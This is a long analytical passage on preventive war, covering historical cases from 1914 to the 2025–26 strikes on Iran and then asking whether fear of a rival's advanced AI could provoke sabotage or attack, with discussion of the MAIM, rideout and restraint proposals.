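The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Few historians would go that far, but German generals in 1914 did reason this way. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 per cent by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring its troops to the German border faster. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready.

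According to the German foreign minister's later account, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him in the spring of 1914 that Germany's enemies would be too strong in two or three years and that the government should bring about a war soon. In July the government backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, knowing that Russia might fight. In 1918 Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor in 1914, told a politician that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense".

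Historians disagree about how much this explains. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders used the crisis to launch a bid for domination they had been considering for years. Konrad Jarausch thought Bethmann took a calculated risk, hoping for a local war and accepting a continental one if it came. Christopher Clark, in a 2012 book, spread responsibility among all the powers.

Fearon's evidence fits Jarausch's account best. German leaders discounted Russian and British warnings as bluff, which they would not have needed to do if they had simply wanted a general war. Moltke's reasoning was clearly preventive, while Bethmann's was more mixed. Once Russia mobilised at the end of July, the generals worried about falling behind within days rather than years, and the argument for attacking became partly pre-emptive.

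### Japan in 1941

In 1941 the Japanese navy had about 70 per cent of the strength of the American navy. Japanese planners expected the figure to fall to 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944, because Congress had approved an enormous shipbuilding programme. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets. That cut off about four-fifths of Japan's oil, and the navy had roughly two years' supply in store.

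Japan planned to cripple the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and hold a ring of islands so wide that the Americans would prefer to negotiate. Its leaders did not expect to conquer the United States. That July, Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor he was not certain of winning at all.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, has argued that Japan's decision to go to war with the United States was a rational choice between terrible options. But Japan could probably have had its oil back if it had given up its war in China, so its decline was partly a result of its own ambitions. Historians also dispute who was responsible for the oil embargo. Jonathan Utley argued that President Franklin Roosevelt had not intended a complete embargo, and that officials led by Dean Acheson produced one by never releasing the money for oil. Waldo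 Heinrichs thought that Roosevelt acted deliberately. If Utley is right, a few officials turned Japan's slow decline into a fast one without a clear decision by their president.

### American arguments about the Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

The United States faced a similar problem as its atomic monopoly ran out. In 1946 General Leslie Groves wrote that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic" they would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied the records from 1945 to 1954 and found that such thinking was surprisingly widespread, even at senior levels.

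Some officials argued for preventive war in public. In a speech in August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called on Americans to be ready to start a war to compel peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech. Soon afterwards the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could break up Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week.

An attack at that time would probably have failed. In 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a war plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the bombs would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The Soviet army could still have overrun much of Western Europe.

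This objection was weaker by 1954, when the United States had hydrogen bombs and more than ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had also begun to worry about the cost of waiting. Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, lists the costs of peace as a separate cause of war, and Powell explains how they can lead to it. If a state holds 0.8 of the prize each year but has to spend 0.4 on arms to keep it, peace is worth 4 in total. A war that costs 0.5 and offers an even chance of winning is worth 4.5, provided that victory would let the state disarm.

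In September 1953 Eisenhower wrote to John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, that an endless contest with the Soviet Union could drive the country to war or dictatorship. They might then have to ask, he added, whether duty required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the United States consider deliberately provoking a war with the Soviet Union. General Matthew Ridgway, the army chief of staff, objected that this was contrary to the country's principles.

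Eisenhower then turned firmly against preventive war. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins. In August he told reporters that he would not listen to anyone who seriously proposed it, and by early 1955 official policy ruled it out. Trachtenberg's evidence shows that important people argued for an attack, but no president ordered one.

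### China as a target, 1961 to 1969

President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would be harder to deter than the Soviet Union, because he thought Chinese leaders cared less about casualties. According to *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, the options Kennedy's officials considered for stopping China's nuclear program included tactical nuclear weapons and saboteurs from Taiwan.

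Kennedy also looked for Soviet help, according to the main study of the American records, by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson (2000). In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested.

A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much, and that China could rebuild whatever the Americans destroyed. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. China tested one a month later. It contained uranium rather than the plutonium American analysts had expected, so they had been partly wrong about what to bomb.

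McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later said that there had been talk of attacking China's nuclear program but no serious plan. Burr and Richelson think Kennedy was more serious than that, and the instructions to Harriman support their view. Within eight years of China's first nuclear test, President Richard Nixon went to Beijing to improve relations.

By 1969 the Soviet Union, China's former ally, was considering attacking China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri river that March, and Soviet leaders regarded Mao as reckless. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 but could deliver few weapons. In August 1969 Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. Nixon told his advisers that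 letting China be crushed was against American interests.

Nobody outside Moscow knows whether the Soviet leaders meant their threats. Fuhrmann lists the case as serious, but the analyst Michael Gerson has argued that the threats were mainly a way to force China to negotiate. The timing supports Gerson's reading, since the Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport in September and border talks began in October. Still, China was frightened enough that October to put its forces on alert and move its leaders out of the capital.

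### Iraq and Syria

Israel attacked much weaker targets. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied. Israeli leaders believed Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for bombs, and wanted to strike before the reactor contained fuel that bombing could scatter. Iranian aircraft had tried and failed to destroy it in 1980. The Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann.

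Whether the raid slowed Iraq's progress towards a bomb is still in dispute. The reactor was open to international inspectors and badly suited to making weapons material. After the attack, Iraq began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who worked from Iraqi sources, argues that the raid strengthened Saddam's commitment to getting a bomb. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, which is compatible with her argument. American aircraft bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991 but missed several because, as Fuhrmann notes, the United States did not know they existed.

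The clearest success was in Syria, where in September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the bombing would be easy but that an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would "create severe blowback". Israel kept quiet about the raid for more than a decade, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and there is no sign that it ever resumed the project.

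In 2003 the United States went much further against Iraq and overthrew its government. US officials said Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but US inspectors later found that the programme had ended in 1991. Debs and Monteiro's theory predicts this kind of mistake.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran was a harder target than Iraq or Syria because it had more sites. Years before the war, Fuhrmann listed six that an attacker would probably have to destroy. Israel attacked in June 2025, and American bombers joined in, striking the complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. US intelligence agencies believed that Iran had stopped its organised weapons programme in 2003. But it had enriched uranium close to weapons grade, which shortened the time it would need to build a bomb.

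The attack destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, has been unable to trace the enriched uranium since. More than 400 kilograms are missing, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) estimates that this could be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing.

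On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again and began a much longer war. Mint's *US intelligence finds Iran's nuclear weapon development timeline unchanged* reports the intelligence estimates that are the best available measure of what the two campaigns achieved. Before June 2025, American agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. After that month's strikes they raised the estimate by about half a year, to between nine months and a year, and it was unchanged two months into the 2026 war.

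The attacks also left the outside world knowing less about Iran's nuclear program. The IAEA told its members in November 2026 that its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency does not know the exact location of an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. Washington is offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear sites and scientists, which suggests that its knowledge also has gaps. By September, President Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike another site, Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

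Some evidence points the other way. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has seen no sign that Iran has tried to repair the bombed sites. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that the loss of its air defences makes Iran less likely to rush to build a bomb, presumably because it could not protect the work.

Iran's missile forces recovered quickly after 2025. Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes* quotes a former American defence official who says Iran fully rebuilt its arsenal in the eight months between the two wars. American agencies estimate it still has between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles.

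The war has been expensive, and the pressure has not worked so far. Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026) reported that the fighting was draining American military stocks and that Iran was still disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Fuhrmann had warned that Iran might respond by closing the strait. In July, American analysts judged that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). Iran now says it will not let inspectors into the damaged sites until the war has ended for good.

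The worked example assumes that the winner of a war keeps the prize permanently. Strikes on Iran only gained the attackers time, and they faced much the same choice again within a year. If a state in the example had to fight every year at a cost of 1, its total cost would be 10, the full value of the prize. *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* describes limited force as a third option between diplomacy and war, but in Iran a war followed its use within nine months.

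### The data on attacks against nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tested what makes such attacks more likely. They listed every occasion between 1941 and 2000 on which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They found that states did so when they felt highly threatened by the other's getting the bomb. Three things raised the threat:

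- a history of violent conflict between the two countries
- a highly autocratic government in the country seeking the bomb
- foreign policy interests that diverged

Fear of retaliation and fear of international condemnation made little difference. Other researchers later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same result for violent conflict. This rules out a calculation error but doesn't test how the two authors classified the cases.

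The finding about retaliation is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's history, in which the United States left China and North Korea alone partly because the consequences of attacking would have been too severe. One possible explanation is that the data combine attacks with serious plans to attack. Suppose leaders consider attacking ten weakly armed countries and ten strongly armed ones, then attack eight of the weak and one of the strong. The threat of retaliation has deterred them, but a count that treats plans and attacks alike shows ten cases in each group and no effect.

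Fuhrmann's history includes several plans that governments dropped:

| When | Who considered attacking | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel's Dimona reactor | Israel destroyed Egypt's air force first |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | A South African enrichment plant | Washington did not agree to help |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant | Officials feared international condemnation, among other things |
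| 1994 | United States | North Korea's nuclear sites | The two countries made a deal |

The North Korean case nearly led to war. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said that his government had been prepared to risk war. The deal broke down in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes also became more common from 1942 to 2023, according to Horschig's *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye*, and the wars with Iran continue the trend. But there are few cases, and most of the attacks happened during wars that had started for other reasons. In 1943, for instance, the Allies bombed a heavy-water plant in Norway to keep Germany from building an atomic bomb, more than a year after Hitler had decided against a crash programme.

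### Few cases, and no decisive weapon

Nearly all the countries whose nuclear sites were attacked had no nuclear weapons and could not have destroyed the attacker. The exception in Fuhrmann's history is Israel, where Iraq fired Scud missiles at the Dimona plant during the 1991 Gulf War but missed by a wide margin. Fuhrmann adds that none of the others was a democracy, although several democracies also worked on a bomb. When the target was a great power, governments considered an attack but did not carry it out. This record is reassuring, but it consists of only three cases: the American arguments about the Soviet Union, the American plans against China and the Soviet threats of 1969. Even if each had carried a one-in-three chance of an attack, there would have been about a 30 per cent chance of all three ending peacefully. Governments also keep such plans secret, so there may be others that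 historians have not found.

A more serious gap is that none of these governments faced a rival close to a weapon everyone agreed would be decisive. In 1949 American officers doubted that even their own atomic bombs could defeat the Soviet Union. After its first test the Soviet Union still needed years to build enough bombs and bombers to threaten American cities, and the State Department expected a Chinese bomb to change little. In the terms of the worked example, power was shifting slowly enough that waiting was bearable.

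Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that superintelligence could bring a much faster shift in power. If a government believed that, the restraint of 1954 and 1964 would be weak evidence that it would wait. But war would be far more destructive now. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union could have dropped only a few bombs on the United States, if any. China could now reply to an attack with hundreds of warheads, and the United States with far more.

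## Whether fear of a rival's AI could lead to attack

Whether the restraint of 1954 and 1964 would hold for AI depends on how fast leaders think AI will shift the balance of power. They would have to decide whether to attack before anyone knew if they were right, so their beliefs might matter more than what the technology could do.

### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the conditions that push a government towards preventive war and asked how they apply to AGI. They study the politics, not the engineering, so they simply assume that rapid progress continues. The paper later became *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, it finds that the odds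 of an attack are highest if leaders believe four things:

- AGI will make economies grow explosively.
- It will give its owner decisive military advantages.
- These changes will come quickly.
- The first country to develop and adopt it will keep its advantage for a long time.

Fear of a rival's AI is more likely to lead to attack if a state expects power to shift quickly and the rival's advantage to last. Powell showed that concessions can make up for a slow shift in power. If the advantage lasts only a year or two, waiting is probably safer than fighting.

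The case for rapid change is strong, but the other beliefs are more doubtful. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose work Burdette and Demelash cite, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by less than 1 per cent over ten years, though AI has since become far more capable. James Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrents is a reason to doubt that AI would bring a decisive military advantage. Leads in AI have been short so far, which suggests that an advantage would not last unless AI speeds up its own development.

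Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state trying to preserve its own monopoly on AGI is more likely to start one than a state trying to prevent a rival's. One plausible reason is that a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to risk war over something that does not yet exist, while a state that already has AGI knows what it can do and may have better weapons to attack with. The United States was in a similar position from 1945 to 1949, when some of its generals wanted to use the atomic monopoly while it lasted. If America gets to AGI first, it may therefore be more likely to attack than China.

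Clark points out that if belief in powerful AI makes an attack more likely, telling officials how powerful AI may become could be dangerous. But keeping quiet seems riskier, because officials would then learn about it suddenly, perhaps in a crisis. They also need to hear the reasons for doubting that a lead would last.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in a RAND exercise gave the US government different advice depending on how much time they thought it had. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures, where sceptics would normally get a hearing.

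RAND has since developed Breakwater, a game about preventive action. The game, described in RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), explores when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI, how their beliefs about timing affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND calls its observations from the early plays initial and presents them with hypotheses. That caution is sensible, since people playing a game about preventive attacks may be readier to launch one than a president whose own cities are at risk. But the game can still reveal misunderstandings that a formula would not show.

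### Denial, punishment and inducement

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller distinguishes strategic reality, meaning what AGI would actually do to the balance of power, from perception, meaning what leaders think it would do. A government may start a war over an imaginary threat, but not over a real one it has overlooked.

Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack: persuading the attacker that it would fail (denial), persuading the attacker that the consequences would be too severe (punishment), and making peace more attractive (inducement).

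Denial, punishment and inducement can each be added to the worked example of preventive war. When war costs the declining state 3, the state attacks because war is worth 2 to it and peace only 1. Denial that cut its chance of victory from 50 to 35 per cent would reduce the value of war to 0.5. Punishment that raised the cost to 5 would reduce it to zero. As an inducement, the rising state could offer a quarter of the prize every year, worth 2.5 in total, but the declining state would have to believe that the offer would last.

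In the AI rivalry, denial might mean spreading out and protecting data centres, and punishment might mean threatening to retaliate for cyberattacks as well as bombing. Inducement could mean guaranteeing a share in the benefits of AI. Inducement is the only one of the three that deals with the declining state's reason for attacking, and the hardest to make believable.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

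Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that the threat of attack could keep the peace. Their 2025 proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rests on five claims:

1. A state that built and controlled a superintelligence could threaten its rivals' survival, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Rivals can't accept either outcome.
2. Rivals can find out that such a project is under way.
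3. They can stop it, because it depends on data centres and power supplies that are hard to protect. Their options would range from covert cyberattacks to military strikes.
4. Every state knows this, so none will try to dominate the others with AI.
5. This is already how things stand. Governments can make the situation more stable by making clear what they would treat as a provocation and how they would respond, and by building data centres away from cities.

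Someone can accept the first four claims as a description without liking the result. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore separates a prediction from a recommendation. The prediction is that threats or acts of sabotage will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that the United States and China should increase their AI capabilities slowly and safely together, while each remains able to sabotage the other.

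The first claim is harder to answer if a rival fears losing control of AI as well as being dominated. Even a Chinese government that fully trusted American intentions might want to stop an American project it thought was unsafe.

### The parallel with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the two are alike. Nuclear deterrence threatened retaliation against a state that used its weapons, whereas MAIM threatens to attack a state for developing advanced AI. That makes MAIM more like Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor.

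The penalties also differ. A Soviet leader who launched a nuclear attack could expect to lose his cities, whereas a government caught trying to build superintelligence might lose some data centres and several months of progress. If it thought success would make it dominant, it might well take that risk.

Waiting is also riskier under MAIM than it was for the superpowers once both had a secure second strike. A state that waits may find that its rival has finished the project or learned to protect it. MAIM can therefore push states to act early, which mutual vulnerability is supposed to prevent.

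The proposal can be defended without the comparison to nuclear deterrence. In a 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued mainly that the alternatives are worse. If rivals would sabotage a superintelligence project anyway, governments may as well discuss the rules in advance. This is a reasonable argument for preparing for a crisis, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would prevent one.

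### Noticing a bid and deciding when to act

IAPS gives reasons for and against thinking that China could follow American progress closely enough. Some of the evidence is easy to find, because leading American companies release models often and build enormous data centres. They also employ thousands of people, any of whom might talk to a spy. But an important advance could be an idea that only a few researchers know, and the government could take over a project and impose much stricter secrecy.

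Even with good intelligence, a state could not be sure when to act. Hendrycks and his co-authors emphasise one danger sign, AI that does AI research without people, with each generation building the next. Suppose people take 100 days to finish a research project and AI does its share of the work instantly. If AI can do 90 per cent of the work, the project takes ten days, and if it can do 99 per cent, it takes one. Most of the acceleration therefore comes when AI can do nearly all the work, and a foreign intelligence service would find it hard to tell 95 per cent from 99.

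David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2025 that this would leave governments too little time to notice and respond, and that they should agree on earlier warning signs. An earlier line would be safer but would also cover more ordinary work, such as using AI to write code, and governments could hardly threaten every company that does that.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need perfect surveillance or an exact line. A company might hold back because it was unsure what a rival would tolerate. The Cold War offers some support for this. Neither superpower knew exactly what would make the other use nuclear weapons in Europe, and both were careful there. But Khrushchev misjudged what Kennedy would accept in Cuba. Vague lines probably work best on governments that are already cautious.

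### How sabotage could escalate

Suppose a state would count being dominated as a loss of 100, and a major war as equally bad. Covert sabotage would bring a direct loss of 5 and a 5 per cent chance of starting that war, for an expected loss of 10. If the sabotage were certain to work, the state would attempt it whenever it thought its chance of being dominated was above 10 per cent. If it worked only half the time, the threshold would be 20 per cent. For an open military strike with the same direct loss but a 40 per cent chance of war, the threshold would be 45 per cent, even if the strike were certain to work.

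Fear of a rival's AI is therefore much more likely to lead to sabotage than to bombing, but sabotage might lead to bombing later. The target would have to decide whether to ignore the sabotage, respond in kind or strike back harder, without knowing whether more attacks were coming. It might also move its project somewhere better protected, leaving the attacker to choose between an open strike and giving up.

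Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of moves by the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone, though the outcome may be bad for both, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In Root's model, risks that threaten both countries can make cooperation possible.

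In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attack shows that commercial ownership does not protect a data centre. It is weak evidence about whether anyone would start a war to stop AGI, because Iran was already at war and was attacking its enemy's economy.

Hendrycks and Khoja can answer that racing without deterrence would not avoid these dangers, because the side that fell behind would still be afraid and nobody would have discussed which responses were tolerable. This is the most persuasive part of their case, but it supports private talks between governments about sabotage more clearly than it supports public threats.

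### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose preparing to withstand an attack instead of threatening one. They recommend making America's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and leave American leaders as many options as possible afterwards, not to win the race or slow it down.

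The term "rideout" comes from nuclear planning, where forces that could ride out an attack gave a president time to decide how to respond. Mueller compares the present to the 1950s, when both superpowers feared a surprise attack, and hopes for something like the late 1960s, when their forces had become much harder to destroy. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger, who started at RAND as a nuclear analyst, says that "time is an asset" in an uncertain situation.

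They also compare the transition to taking a boat through unmapped rapids, where finishing matters more than finishing first. They argue that governments have only limited control over how fast AI develops and that progress will probably be uneven, so the dangerous period may last longer than people who expect a sudden leap to AGI think.

Rideout conflicts with MAIM over protecting data centres. If MAIM is right, rivals are reassured when they can damage an AI project, and protecting it would make them more nervous. Depending on its purpose, a protected data centre could resemble either a hardened missile silo, which reassured both sides in the Cold War, or a missile shield, which did not. Protecting a data centre that runs hospitals and banks threatens nobody, but protecting the site where a government is training a superintelligence might look like preparation for dominance. The same chips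 can do both jobs, so a rival might not believe that a data centre is only for civilian use.

Rideout is still the easier policy to carry out, because it needs no agreement with China and most of it would also help against criminals and accidents. Protecting hospitals, power grids and banks would have few strategic drawbacks. Rideout would do less to reassure a rival that expected to lose permanently, because that rival would still not know what the United States would do with AGI.

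Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Like MAIM, his approach addresses the danger that a great power afraid of being subjugated might start a preventive war, but he does not want to rely on threats of sabotage. Restraint limits what each side does, and assurance helps the other side believe that those limits are being kept. Both depend on commitments that a much stronger state might later break.

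### Demonstrating restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive advantage. They call such a threat "trampling." They think restraint would serve American interests because avoiding a war with a country of nearly equal power is worth more than keeping the ability to trample it.

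They describe two obstacles. The power-shift problem is that a penalty that matters to the United States today might not matter to a much more powerful United States. If AI made the economy ten times larger, a $1 trillion fine would be about as painful as a $100 billion fine is now. The type-shift problem is that intentions change. A new president may want different things, and the same president may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. A gesture that honestly reveals today's intentions would solve neither problem.

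Spending money fails to reassure a rival for the same reason that some gestures fail in Kydd's theory of costly signals, because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and a preventive war would be a loss of 30 for either. A restrained government would pay up to 30 to avoid the war, and an aggressive one would pay up to 130 to avoid it and gain dominance. The aggressive government would match any payment the restrained one was willing to make, so no payment could show that a government was restrained.

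A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise works better in principle, but it has to be at least 100 to stop the aggressive government, and damage to its reputation might be only 5. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a state with a decisive advantage may no longer care what other countries think.

Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining many weaker measures. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand more say over a first strike and over secret weapons programmes. The wording would need care. A 2014 bill covered combat involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, but an AI-enabled attack might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

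Other ideas are much more speculative:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy them. Chinese companies that rent chips abroad are already exposed in this way, though not by choice.
- Engineers could build weapons that work only in response to an attack. Both sides would have to trust that nobody could trick the weapons or secretly build ordinary ones.
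- Important American systems could shut down automatically after a first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar rule, under which UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025.

Patell and Guest admit that the United States seems very unlikely to accept anything like this today. Some of the milder measures could also backfire. For example, new rules for AI-designed secret weapons might persuade China that such weapons were close.

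Government restraint would also not be enough if foreigners think that companies work for the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo as an example of American state power, although a private company built it.

### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

Preventing an attack is hardest if China is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage and wants to use it to destroy the Chinese state. Patell and Guest think real governments will be less sure. China might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would get it, or that the United States would use it that way.

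In the earlier example, an open strike made sense above a 45 per cent chance of domination. If China were certain that America would gain a decisive advantage, it would attack if it thought America more than 45 per cent likely to use it. But if China thought there was a 70 per cent chance that such an advantage was possible, and an 80 per cent chance that America would then get it, the chance of America gaining the advantage would be 56 per cent. Even if China thought America 80 per cent likely to use it, the chance of domination would be just under 45 per cent, and China would hold back. American promises not to use the advantage would therefore not have to be very convincing to prevent an attack.

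Restraint may be less useful for preventing covert sabotage than for preventing war. The threshold for sabotage was 10 per cent, so with the same doubts China would hold back only if it thought trampling less than about 18 per cent likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately. The two positions are closer than they look if trust can be partial, because a rival needs only enough trust to prefer waiting to attacking. If the rival thinks it could catch up within a few years, American promises would only have to hold until then.

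### How AI differs from a nuclear programme

A government that wanted to stop a nuclear programme could usually look for a reactor or an enrichment plant and expect the programme to lead to a test. In late September 1964, Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, announced that China might soon explode a nuclear device, and China did so just over two weeks later. In 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive debris within days of the first Soviet test.

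AGI may arrive without a clear event like a nuclear test. Its developers might disagree about whether they had built it, and outsiders would know even less. Leaders would then have no obvious deadline that might push them into attacking, but they would also have no clear sign that it was too late to attack. The United States largely stopped considering an attack on China's nuclear programme after the 1964 test, whereas a state worried about a rival's AGI could go on considering one for years.

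An attack on AI would also be easier to recover from. A company can copy a trained model to another site, so destroying one data centre need not destroy the model. A country whose compute was growing 3.3-fold a year, the recent world rate, could lose half its chips and be back to its original total in about four months, if new chips kept arriving on schedule and it had somewhere to run them. After a year it would have 2.8 times its original total, compared with 3.3 times without the attack.

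A four-month delay would matter when the gap between American and Chinese models is only about six and a half months, but destroying half the chips in the United States would mean hitting many sites on American soil. An attack that large would probably start a war, and a small one would gain little time. An attack would gain more just before a breakthrough that made the winner's lead permanent, but the attacker would have to know when that breakthrough was coming.

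Some forms of sabotage would be deniable, since software and hardware often fail on their own. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010. Most experts hold the United States and Israel responsible, but neither has officially admitted it. Deniability can prevent escalation because the victim can avoid a public response. But it weakens deterrence, because a government that does not know it was attacked, or by whom, cannot learn to stop what it was doing. A government might also blame a rival for an ordinary failure.

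Taiwan has no close equivalent in the nuclear cases, because it makes most of the advanced chips that both rivals need. If its plants stopped working and no other supplier filled the gap, a country whose compute would have grown 3.3-fold in a year would end the year with no more than it had at the start. Losing half its existing chips while new ones kept arriving would be a much smaller setback.

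The United States would lose more growth than China because it buys far more of these chips. Chinese companies would lose foreign chips too, but Huawei could keep producing. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei will make about as much compute in 2026 as all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. A Chinese leader who feared an American breakthrough would therefore have another reason to blockade Taiwan, besides China's claim to the island.

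The scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested in a US Army journal in 2021 that Taiwan could deter an invasion by threatening to destroy its own chip plants. The threat relies on China needing the plants, so it would work poorly against a Chinese government that mainly wanted to stop the United States from getting chips from them.

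## Alliances under a technology race

Nobody knows whether the United States would go to war to protect Taiwan and its chip plants. American governments have kept the answer vague since they ended their defence treaty with the island in 1980, because a firm promise might encourage Taiwan to take risks and a firm refusal might encourage China to invade. Every alliance faces some version of this problem. A race for a powerful new technology makes it harder, because the leading country also has to decide how much of the technology to share.

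### Abandonment and entrapment

An ally can desert a state in a crisis (abandonment) or drag it into a war over something the state doesn't care about (entrapment). Glenn Snyder took these terms from an earlier book by Michael Mandelbaum and argued in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) that reducing one danger tends to increase the other. Full support makes an ally less likely to leave, but may make it more stubborn towards the common enemy. It also weakens the protector's bargaining power, because the ally no longer has to earn the support. Vague promises restrain an ally better, but may drive it to look for protection elsewhere.

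An enemy also hears the promises a state makes to its ally, and firm promises deter it best. A state that wants both to deter its enemy and to restrain its ally therefore has to send mixed messages. Before 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, understood that Britain's closer ties with France and Russia were frightening Germany, but he feared losing both partners if he reassured the Germans. His clear warning that Britain would not stay neutral reached Germany too late to change its decisions.

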